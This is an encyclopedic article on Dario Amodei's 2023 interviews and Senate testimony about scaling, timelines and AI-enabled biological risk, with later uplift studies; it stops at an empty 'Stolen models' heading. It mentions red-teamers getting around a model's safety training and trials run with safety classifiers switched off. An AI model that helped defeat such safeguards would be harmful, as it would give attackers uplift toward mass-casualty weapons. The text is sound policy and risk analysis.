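# Dario Amodei's 2023 interviews and Senate testimony

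## Who was speaking, where and when

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of language models. Between July and October 2023, he described his expectations and fears about AI in a series of interviews and one appearance before Congress. He told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over about the same period a model might sound like a generally well-educated person. In an interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

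### From physics to Anthropic

Amodei, born in 1983, came to AI late. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, describes his route. He studied physics as an undergraduate, when AI still looked to him like science fiction. Reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that AI was worth taking seriously, but the machine learning of the day did not excite him. He instead did a doctorate at Princeton on networks of nerve cells, because the brain was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study. Around 2012 artificial neural networks began to work well, first at recognising images, and in 2014 he joined a US laboratory run by the Chinese search company Baidu and led by the researcher Andrew Ng.

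The job there was to build the best speech recognition system possible, with plenty of recordings and chips. Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that he tried the simplest experiments he could think of: adding layers to the network, training it for longer, feeding it new data and repeating the old data less. The results improved in very consistent patterns. He called this beginner's luck, since a newcomer had no reason to look for a cleverer idea.

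After a year at Google Brain, Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and stayed for nearly five years. He led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Given five English sentences with their French translations and a sixth sentence in English, GPT-2, from 2019, could translate the sixth into French, though terribly. Amodei told Midha that some people saw a bad translation program, while he and his colleagues saw a program that had picked up the pattern without being trained to translate. GPT-3 was much larger and could write simple programs in Python, although Python made up somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent of the text the team had collected from the web.

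Seven people, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI at the beginning of 2021 to found Anthropic, and Daniela became its president. The accounts of why they left differ in tone but could all be true. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the siblings described a "focused research bet" on making models larger and making them safe at the same time, which they wanted a whole organisation to pursue. Roose (2023), in the New York Times profile *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, reported that the founders had come to think OpenAI too commercial, which is the only complaint in the three accounts. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) attributed the departure to a wish to build a more trusted model.

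By July 2023 Anthropic had about 150 employees (Roose counted 160) and had raised more than a billion dollars. It had built a first version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because employees feared misuse. On 11 July 2023 it released Claude 2, which anyone in the United States could use. Two weeks later, Amodei warned the Senate about the same technology.

### What a language model is

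A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, roughly the next word. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine its predictions. These numbers start out arbitrary, so the predictions are useless at first. In training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then checks which word did come next and computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that word. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one in two, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The average of these penalties is called the loss. The program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

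Amodei said models train on hundreds of billions to trillions of words, while a person encounters perhaps hundreds of millions before the age of 18. Nobody writes grammar or arithmetic into the program, but he said the model learns them anyway because good prediction requires them. Continuing "two plus two equals" requires the answer, and continuing a story in which Mary puts something in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing requires some understanding of what Mary believes.

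In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei gave senators a rule of thumb for roughly measuring how capable an AI system will be, which is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number and speed of the chips determine the available compute, or amount of calculation, and the algorithms determine how much the developer gets out of it. He estimated to Midha that the most expensive models in 2023 cost about $100 million to make, give or take a factor of two. The developer is paying for a set of weights, which are the model itself. Copying them costs almost nothing, which is why he talked so much about theft.

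A model fresh from this training will continue any text, however vile, so developers train it further. In the older method, which Amodei helped to invent at OpenAI, people choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic's own method, constitutional AI, replaces most of this human feedback with a written list of principles. After the model carries out a task, such as summarising an article, a second copy of the model judges whether the answer follows the principles. Training then pushes the first copy towards answers that do. In 2023 the list was about five pages long. It borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, because Anthropic wanted to add as little of its own as it could.

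It was hard for an outsider to tell how well this worked. Roose, who had early access, said he had no idea whether Claude was as safe as advertised. He found it somewhat better guarded than its rivals but also "dull and preachy". Amodei told Patel that further training of this sort leaves the worrying knowledge in the model and only teaches it not to express that knowledge.

### The appearances of 2023

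Seven occasions matter for what follows. The dates are those of publication, except for the two live events.

- 10 July: Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a business conference in Deer Valley, Utah. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune put the questions, and Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported the answers the same day. The audience was executives and investors.
- 11 July: Roose's profile, for newspaper readers. Roose had spent weeks inside Anthropic's offices, at the company's invitation.
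- 21 July: Hard Fork, a technology podcast for general listeners. The New York Times' *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) shared its 72 minutes with a discussion of a Netflix series.
- 25 July: the Senate hearing, with written testimony and a shorter spoken statement, for legislators.
- 8 August: the interview with Patel, just under two hours long. Patel's questions assume a listener who knows the field or is willing to catch up.
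- 25 September: the conversation with Midha, for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), before a room full of company founders, some of them possible customers.
- 6 October: The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), an hour and 49 minutes. Bartlett invests in software companies at Redpoint Ventures, and the show offers its listeners lessons in being a better chief executive, investor or board member. Redpoint reissued the episode for AI enthusiasts as Unsupervised Learning's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI*.

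Publication dates are a slightly misleading guide to the order in which Amodei said things. Patel says the Senate testimony happened "last week", so he and Amodei must have talked around the beginning of August. According to the notes to a16z's *AI Revolution*, the Midha conversation also took place in August, although it came out seven weeks after Patel's. Only the Bartlett interview clearly took place in the autumn.

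Amodei had time to weigh each word of his written testimony, but the Patel interview is a transcript of fast speech and contains errors. It has "immune feedback" once for "human feedback", and "atom" and "STD" for Adam and SGD, two standard training algorithms. A single odd word in the transcript is therefore weak evidence of what he said.

The hearing had the most formal setting of the seven. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law met at 3:07 p.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists three other senators as present: Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn. Amodei spoke first and was the only witness with a product to sell. He testified under oath beside two professors,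 Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

The senators at the hearing already believed that AI was dangerous. The subcommittee had held two earlier hearings on the subject, and Blumenthal wanted to use this one to "write real laws, enforceable laws". On the Friday before, seven companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed these but called them unspecific and unenforceable, and said he had come to favour a regulatory agency, with licences for high-risk development and independent testing. He added that the witnesses' written statements had reinforced the public's nightmares. Hawley was worried that two or three corporations would control AI and become "basically governments unto themselves", and pointed out that the largest technology firms had invested in the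 companies under discussion. Blumenthal therefore already agreed with much of what Amodei would ask for, while Hawley had reason to distrust anyone in Amodei's position.

Amodei introduced Anthropic to the senators by describing its research on constitutional AI, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do) and interpretability (trying to work out why a model behaves as it does). In his written testimony, he grouped the dangers by how soon he expected them, much as he had in Utah two weeks earlier. In the few minutes he had to speak, he discussed only the medium-term group, the misuse of models that had become good at science.

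### In what sense these were the first

Amodei had given interviews before 2023. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, questioned him at length when he was a researcher at OpenAI. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) followed a few months later, when he was leading OpenAI's safety research. At about the same stage of his career, the Future of Life Institute had him on its podcast to discuss his paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with the risk researcher Seth Baum. The institute interviewed him again after he became a chief executive, in a two-hour conversation with him and Daniela Amodei that appeared in March 2022.

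That 2022 conversation is a good baseline for the 2023 appearances. Its audience was already concerned with AI safety, and it dealt largely with research strategy, recent papers and jobs at Anthropic. Asked about the danger to humanity as a whole, Amodei called the argument at least potentially legitimate, but doubted "how much value there is in talking about that". He preferred to work on the faults of existing models and learn from those, though sixteen months later he discussed the danger with senators.

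In 2023 Amodei spoke to people outside the field, as the head of a company whose model they could try, and gave them dates, a probability and a list of things for the government to do. He did all of this together for the first time that year. If the series is defined by that combination, it begins in Utah on 10 July, and the Senate testimony is its most careful statement and the Patel interview its fullest.

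### "Boring and low profile"

Near the end of their conversation, Patel asked Amodei why he was so much less visible than the heads of other AI companies, with no posts on Twitter and hardly any podcasts. Amodei had mentioned appearing on another podcast the week before, but he accepted the premise and said he was proud of being thought boring.

Amodei gave two reasons, the first of which concerned his own judgement. He had watched people he worked with tie their incentives to the approval of a crowd, and thought this could destroy a person's mind and in some cases their soul. His example was a researcher who becomes known on Twitter as a sceptic of deep learning, privately begins to change their mind, and cannot say so because their followers came for the scepticism. The second reason concerned the public. Amodei disliked companies being treated as contests between their chief executives,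 which he compared to a "cage match". He said that "friendly faces can be misleading" and wanted people to look at the "nameless, bureaucratic institution and its incentives" instead of at him.

In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Semafor reported. That summer, Fortune (2025) covered his dispute with the chip maker Nvidia over regulation. By June 2026, he was publishing essays that called for legal powers to stop dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

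The advice to look at the institution still holds, including for Anthropic. In 2023 the company needed very large sums from investors, and several of the audiences listed above were investors or customers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to counterbalance these commercial pressures. Amodei described it to Patel as a group of people versed in AI alignment, national security and philanthropy that would over time gain the power to appoint most of Anthropic's board. The trust would make decisions only for the company, and he did not think that either should decide about human-level AI on behalf of humanity. He said that every traditional investor asked about the trust, and that some shrugged while others were alarmed that "this body of random people" might, within legal limits, steer the company against shareholders' interests.

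## Scaling, and how soon AI would match people

Amodei's 2023 forecasts all rest on scaling, the regular improvement of models as their makers use more compute and data. Patel opened *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* by asking why scaling works. Amodei replied that nobody knows and called it "almost entirely an empirical fact". They spent most of the next forty minutes discussing how much anyone can forecast from such a fact.

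### Loss and ability

Scaling predicts a model's loss. Amodei said the predictions sometimes hold to several significant figures, which he would not expect outside physics. But they do not show when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where forecasters predict averages well but struggle with a particular day.

Abilities can seem to appear suddenly partly because of how people score them. Amodei described a model learning to add. The probability it gives to the correct sum may climb from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 1,000. The loss on that answer, −ln *p*, falls from 13.8 to 6.9, which reflects steady progress. A tester who counts only correct answers sees almost no improvement, because a model at one in 1,000 still gets nearly every sum wrong. Three more tenfold increases would bring the probability to 1, and the model would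 seem to have learned addition suddenly. Amodei did not know what changes inside the model as this happens.

Amodei offered a tentative explanation for why the loss curve is so smooth, though he admitted he was waving his hands. Language contains a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer, subtler ones. Each tenfold increase in scale lets a model capture more of the tail. That would explain why bigger models are better, but he said it was "not clear at all" why the improvement should be so smooth.

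Amodei did not expect good values to emerge from scale, because learning to predict text teaches a model about the world but does not determine what values it should have. He thought developers would have to supply those separately.

### The "big blob of compute"

Amodei came to this view between 2014 and 2017. After his speech recognition work, he saw the same regularity in programs that played the video game Dota, and in robotics. He thought robotics, which many people considered a counterexample, only lacked data. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told him soon after they met that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that researchers should mostly remove obstacles.

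He wrote the idea up in a memo about a "big blob of compute", which he showed to a few people and had still not published in 2023. It named seven things that matter, most of which he recalled for Patel, though he had forgotten the last. The core of the list was the scale of the model and its compute, the quantity of data, its quality, and a loss function (the thing training tries to reduce) rich enough to reward the right behaviour. The design of the network also has to suit the data. Older networks for text lost information from much earlier in a passage, while the transformer, the design behind today's language models, can draw on the whole passage. On this view the transformer mattered more because it removed that obstacle than because it added a new source of intelligence. The calculations also have to be numerically stable.

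Two of Amodei's other remarks complicate this idea. In 2020 he suspected that further scaling might be less efficient than adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Scaling then went further than he had expected. He also could not explain why models need so much more text than people do when he estimated that they were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the human brain, counting its synapses. He compared this to the experimental results that 19th-century physicists could not explain, and said it did not matter much as long as scaling continued.

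Patel asked Amodei what he would conclude if progress stopped short of human level. Amodei thought developers might run out of data or compute, though he would not have bet on either. If a much larger model in 2024 turned out no better, and no change of architecture helped, he would blame next-word prediction. A few rare words may determine whether a computer program works, but most of the loss comes from common, superficial ones, so the model could fail to learn the words that matter. Developers would then need reinforcement learning, which he expected to be slower because somebody has to design the reward.

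By 2026 developers were using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Patel interviewed Amodei again early that year in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said next-word training was still yielding gains, with a second phase of reinforcement learning on top of it. He said this phase scaled in the same way, and that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose with the logarithm of training time. Patel objected that nobody had published a general scaling law for reinforcement learning. He also raised an argument he drew from the researcher Richard Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built exercises to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei answered that the exercises serve to make the model general, as varied text did for GPT-2.

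He told Patel that he still held the 2017 hypothesis. It has survived, but it is also hard to refute. When he listed its factors from memory in 2026, he included training time, which he had not mentioned in 2023, and left out model size. He had said in 2023 that there could as easily be five factors, or nine. Because the hypothesis allows for better data, objectives and architectures, it is consistent with most of what happened in AI after he wrote it down. A "much bigger" model in 2024 that was no better would have counted against it, but by his account that did not happen.

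### The sum for the Senate

In his written Senate testimony, Amodei gave a growth rate for each factor in his rule of thumb (chips times speed times algorithms) but did not multiply the rates together. By his figures, chip speed doubles every one to two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 to 2 a year.

| Growth factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2 | 5 |
| Speed of chips, per year | 1.4 | 2 |
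| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | 2 | 2 |
| All three, after one year | 5.7 | 20 |
| All three, after two years | 32 | 400 |
| All three, after three years | 181 | 8,000 |

After three years the high estimate is 44 times the low one, so the calculation alone could not support a forecast as narrow as "two to three years".

A more basic problem is that the product measures what goes into a model. Amodei called it a rough measure of a system's "power or intelligence", but a model with 400 times the input is not 400 times as intelligent in any testable sense. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in the product cuts loss by a tenth. A 32-fold increase would then cut loss by 15 percent, and a 400-fold increase by 24 percent. Knowing the loss would still not be enough to predict what the model could do, for the reasons Amodei gave in his weather and arithmetic examples.

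He was more careful with Patel about a week later. He said that "the scaling laws are starting to bend", with extra compute reducing loss by less, while scores on practical tests kept rising in roughly a straight line. He added that the last small improvements in prediction might still matter a great deal, and could be the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by some other physicist. In his written testimony to the Senate, he left this out and said instead that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke. At the hearing, Blumenthal took up the three factors and called the result "an inexorable flow of development", according to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*.

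A developer's budget determines how many chips it can use. In his conversation with Midha, Amodei expected the most expensive models to cost about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion in 2025, perhaps as much as $10 billion. Starting from $100 million, that is growth of up to ten times a year. This is faster than the growth in chips he had described to the senators, although newer chips also cost more each. He did not expect the cost of running the models to rise in proportion, because by his rule 100 times the compute goes into a model 10 times as large, trained on 10 times the data.

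AI companies seldom publish the cost of a single model, so the 2025 figure is hard to check. Spending did rise, as he expected. In early 2026 he told Patel that he could not risk buying a trillion dollars of compute a year for 2027, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue growth fell even slightly short. The company's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion, which was also the top of his range for the cost of a single model in 2025.

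### An hour's conversation

Twenty-eight minutes into the 2023 interview, Patel asked when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He chose the point at which a person could talk to the model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought this "could happen in two or three years", that is, between August 2025 and August 2026.

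He worded the forecast modestly, saying "could", and made it conditional on companies or governments not slowing development for the sake of safety. He was forecasting what the technology and the money allowed. He added that a model at this threshold might not threaten humanity's existence, be able to take over most AI research, or seriously change the economy. Those could come at various later times, in an order he found "murky". Earlier in the interview, though, he had been bolder about a similar list, saying he suspected all the thresholds would arrive "within a few years".

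Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and explained why on The Logan Bartlett Show that October, according to the show's notes. His answer to Patel suggests one good reason to avoid it. The models of 2023 were close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but made stupid mistakes in simple proofs. This didn't fit his earlier picture of intelligence as a single scale, with the village idiot and Einstein so close together near the top that a machine would pass both almost at once.

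As an example of a missing ability, he said that models could be very good at programming but could not yet "quite prove" the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger and which mathematicians first proved in 1896. This is now the most outdated of his remarks, because by late 2026 AI systems were solving problems that had been open for decades.

The models of 2026 also fulfilled the conversation forecast on its most natural reading, which is that an hour's talk would not reveal the gaps one expects in a poorly educated person. Patel told Amodei "You were right" in early 2026, halfway through the period, though he was reporting an impression and cited no experiment. He also remembered the forecast a little differently, as one about systems that would be "hard to tell" apart from an educated person. That is a stricter test, close to the Turing test,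 in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the machine. A model can fail it by knowing too much. Amodei remarked in 2026 that a model that had completed only its first training knew more than he did about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and an attentive judge with an hour might grow suspicious of somebody who knew so much about all three.

Some critics think Amodei keeps pushing back his dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that he had forecast something that sounded like AGI in two to three years, and that 20 months later he was still forecasting it in two to three years. The commenter compared this with Elon Musk's annual promises of self-driving cars. But the two forecasts described different levels of ability. By 2025 Amodei was predicting what he calls a "country of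 geniuses in a data center", meaning systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners that can do any work a person does on a computer. In 2023 he had explicitly declined to promise anything like that.

The complaint has some merit. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he expected the country of geniuses in 2026 or perhaps 2027. In early 2026 he told Patel that it was one to two years away, maybe one to three, with about 50-50 confidence, which moved the date back by about a year. His casual descriptions of progress have also changed little. In late 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that models were "starting to get to PhD level". More than a year later he said they were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", although he added that they had gone further in programming.

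### Why passing for educated was not enough

The forecast came true, but Patel was not satisfied. He had assumed in 2023 that a machine that could talk like an educated person for an hour could also automate large parts of office work, and it had not done so. This is the best argument that the forecast did not measure anything important. Conversation is a weak test because the human does much of the work by choosing the topic, noticing errors and deciding what comes next. An hour is also too short to show whether the machine would improve with experience.

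Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Claude was like an intern in most areas and better than anyone at Anthropic in a few, but that chatbots were built to answer one or a few questions and had no lifetime of experience to draw on. He said models also lost track during extended tasks, but he expected reinforcement learning to fix that without much additional compute.

In 2026 the two men argued about what was still missing. Patel employs video editors, who over many months learn what he and his audience like. He had also tried using models for text-only jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. Their work was perhaps a seven out of ten, and he had no way to help them improve, so he still hired people. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain that a model is new to the company. It can read the entire codebase, which might take a new employee six months to understand,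 and a million tokens (fragments of text about the size of a word) would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel thought programming was a special case because the code itself records most of what a newcomer needs to know, and few other jobs leave such a record. Amodei did not really answer that, but he thought there was a good chance that developers would solve learning on the job within a year or two, and that the industry could earn trillions without it.

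### Slow customers

His 2023 expectations about business were vaguer and have held up well. He told Patel that a company could have a chatbot able in principle to do everything its customer service department does, and still struggle to fit it into the way people work. He said that showing a model can do a task is very different from having 100,000 people use it, and that many customers were already spending heavily without finding the best uses. "I think it's all going to be a mess," he said, and he called his record on commercial predictions terrible.

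Anthropic's revenue then grew about tenfold a year. According to figures Amodei gave Patel in 2026, it rose from zero to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Individual programmers and start-ups adopted Claude Code, the company's programming tool, many months before large firms did. Large firms take longer because they have to involve their lawyers and security staff, and then explain the spending to managers, for example $50 million for a company with 3,000 developers.

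Patel suspected that this talk of slow adoption was an excuse, or "cope". Firms constantly hire people, even though hiring is slow and risky. A model can read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that likes it can run as many copies as it wants. If models could do the work, they ought to be easier to take on than people, so slow adoption would suggest that they cannot. Amodei partly agreed, and did not believe that AGI had basically arrived and was only waiting for customers to catch up. But the order in which customers adopted Claude Code supports his explanation, since start-ups and large firms were buying the same product. Both explanations are probably true, and revenue figures cannot show how much of the delay is due to each.

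### AI that speeds up AI research

The most consequential threshold is the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI. In 2023 Amodei described a snowball effect in which models first make researchers more productive, then match them, and eventually become the main contributors. He thought this basic logic was likely right but distrusted every detailed model of it. He also said that a model that beat the average person at every task might contribute little, because AI research depends on perhaps a thousand leading experts and a model has to be good enough to speed up those experts' work.

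Two and a half years later he put numbers on it, telling Patel that programming models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months before. The figure seems small beside his other claims, that AI was by then writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic and that some engineers there wrote none. He reconciled the two with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Even if AI did a sixth of the work instantly, the whole would go only 1.2 times as fast, which is his 20 percent. Writing code is only one part of a software engineer's job, and the other parts increasingly limit the total speed-up.

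Patel doubted that the gain was real. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well. They thought AI tools had made them more productive, but they got about 20 percent less done. He also asked why the leading companies kept overtaking one another every few months if good programming models help build the next model faster. Amodei answered that a 5 percent advantage is too small to notice, and that the advantage was only now becoming large enough to matter. On the study, he said Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and could see the gains in how often it released models. But Anthropic has a stake in this estimate of its own productivity, and the programmers in the study had also been confident that the tools helped them.

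He expected the speed-up to keep growing along a steep but smooth curve, to 25 and then 40 percent. He expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end within one to two years. He was slightly less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2023 he had thought models were "just on the cusp" of connecting biological knowledge to make discoveries.

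## Biological misuse, stolen models and the requests to Congress

Amodei thought biology was the field where models were closest to making discoveries, because knowing many facts is useful there. The same knowledge could help someone start an epidemic, and he focused his Senate testimony on that danger.

### Why the medium term

In his written testimony, Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks, already present or about to be, were loss of privacy, copyright disputes, bias, factual errors and propaganda. In the medium term, which he put at two to three years away, models might become good enough at science and engineering for people to use them for large-scale destruction. They might also shift the balance of power between countries. The long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and become hard to control, which in the extreme case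 could threaten humanity as a whole. He thought unemployment would take a different form in each period, so it did not fit neatly into any one group.

Amodei focused on the medium term. The short-term risks were in the news every day, and he expected them to come up at the hearing anyway. He called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" but thought they were too abstract and distant for legislators to tackle directly, and suggested working on nearer dangers as practice. He similarly told Patel that misuse would come first, because models would probably not be autonomous enough within two years to cause the worst misalignment problems, though those "might not be very far behind". The medium-term focus also suited the senators, who could worry about weapons in the wrong hands without having a view about machines with their own goals.

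### The argument about biology

A large biological attack takes many steps, and some require knowledge that people cannot find with a search engine or in a textbook. Few people have that knowledge, and Amodei told the senators that this scarcity helps keep the public safe.

Anthropic had spent six months testing whether its models could supply the missing information. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), leading biosecurity experts worked with the model for more than 150 hours. They used a version without the public model's monitoring, learned to get around its training, and helped develop tests of its abilities. The model rarely gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers in most areas, but did so more often in others. An attacker would need many correct answers in a row, and the model was too unreliable for that.

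But larger models did better than smaller ones, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. Amodei extended the trend and concluded that there was a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out an attack.

This was a forecast of what would happen without safeguards. Anthropic had found that simple changes to training made harmful answers less common, and it had added filters to its public model. Amodei worried more about people these measures would not stop, because they had built their own model, stolen one or adapted one that was free to download.

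When Patel asked him to be more concrete, Amodei said that various people had misunderstood the point. Anyone could get a model to say frightening things about smallpox, but they could often find the same things on Google, so this did not particularly worry him. He thought such demonstrations obscured the real danger, which was that models might learn to supply practical know-how, such as how to tell why a laboratory procedure has failed. This knowledge is scattered across many books or not written down at all. Models mostly could not help with it yet, and when they could, they sometimes made things up. Patel compared the trend to a model learning arithmetic, with the chance of a right answer rising from one in 100 to one in ten, and Amodei agreed.

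Amodei gave the senators a more confident forecast of the biological risks than he gave Patel's listeners about a week later. In his written testimony he spoke of a substantial risk. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end of the hearing he urged the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024". He told Patel that the trend showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years, but a few minutes later he said it "could be 50-50".

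### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic did not publish the study's data, which it called highly sensitive. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said the officials he had already briefed found the results disquieting. Anthropic had good reason for the secrecy, since a full report would have shown readers which questions to ask, but it left outsiders unable to check the trend on which the forecast depended.

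The study also had a gap that secrecy does not explain. As of July 2023, Anthropic had expert opinion and some test scores, but it had not measured how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with the internet alone, which is the effect that matters and the one it was forecasting. The company believed this effect was "likely small today" but growing, and it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

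Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation". But helping with a long biological project is a specific ability, and he told Patel that predicting a specific ability is like forecasting the weather on a particular day. The ability could therefore have arrived earlier or later than he forecast.

Patel also brought up GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Amodei had worked on the announcement. Patel said the fear now looked laughable. Amodei replied that the announcement had described an experiment, meant to establish a habit of caution while nobody knew what was dangerous. He compared it to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA before anybody knew whether it could do serious harm. He added that people judge such a warning by whether they think the organisation is prone to hype, and wondered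 whether the public can take in any message more complicated than "this thing right here is dangerous". He said researchers had "enormously more evidence" by 2023.

Amodei's defence of the GPT-2 decision is reasonable, but it gives little support to the biology forecast. A habit of caution does little harm if the feared danger never comes, but he was asking Congress to act by a particular date.

### How the forecast turned out

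The earliest controlled evidence went against Amodei. RAND (2024), a US research institute, had teams of researchers play hostile groups and plan a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some, chosen at random, also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts then scored the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment of similar design that found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. This result fits Anthropic's view in 2023 that the effect was still small, so it is weak evidence about the trend.

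Anthropic ran similar trials on its later models. In the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, novices who used the model did somewhat better than people without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Those who used Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

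Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any earlier Claude model had needed. Separate AI systems called classifiers scan questions and answers for weapons-related material, and the company pays people who find ways past them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said "we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, 2025, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-2 but held that model back instead of releasing it with protections.

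A good plan does not give anyone the practical skill to carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory work and found no benefit from Claude, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models with the safety classifiers switched off.

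Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

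The results are very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts also tried. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost nine in ten participants said that safeguards had given them little trouble, which counts against any forecast that relies on safeguards to prevent the harm.

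Amodei's two to three years ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, and it wrote at the launch that models of this class carried a "substantial risk of uplift", meaning that they could increase what a malicious person can do. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) goes further and describes the possible uplift as significant, with capabilities that such a person "could not find anywhere else". Anthropic at first diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August it narrowed this restriction, which cut diversions by about 85 percent, but it still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

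By Anthropic's own assessment, the forecast came true roughly on time. The independent evidence supports part of it. Models had become very good at supplying knowledge by mid-2025, but Hong and colleagues did not find that they supplied "all the missing pieces" to a novice in a laboratory, and Fable 5 came out almost a year after that trial. Anthropic's August post gives no figures for the uplift, so outsiders have to trust the company, much as they did in 2023. One reason to believe it is that the block worked against Anthropic's own aims, since Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research, where the company hopes to do a great deal of good.

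Amodei's forecast was about models without safeguards, so it could have been right even if nobody ever carries out such an attack. The safeguards might not stay in place, however. Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic's rules are voluntary, that the company itself judges whether it has kept them, and that breaking them carries no outside penalty except possible damage to its reputation.

### Stolen models

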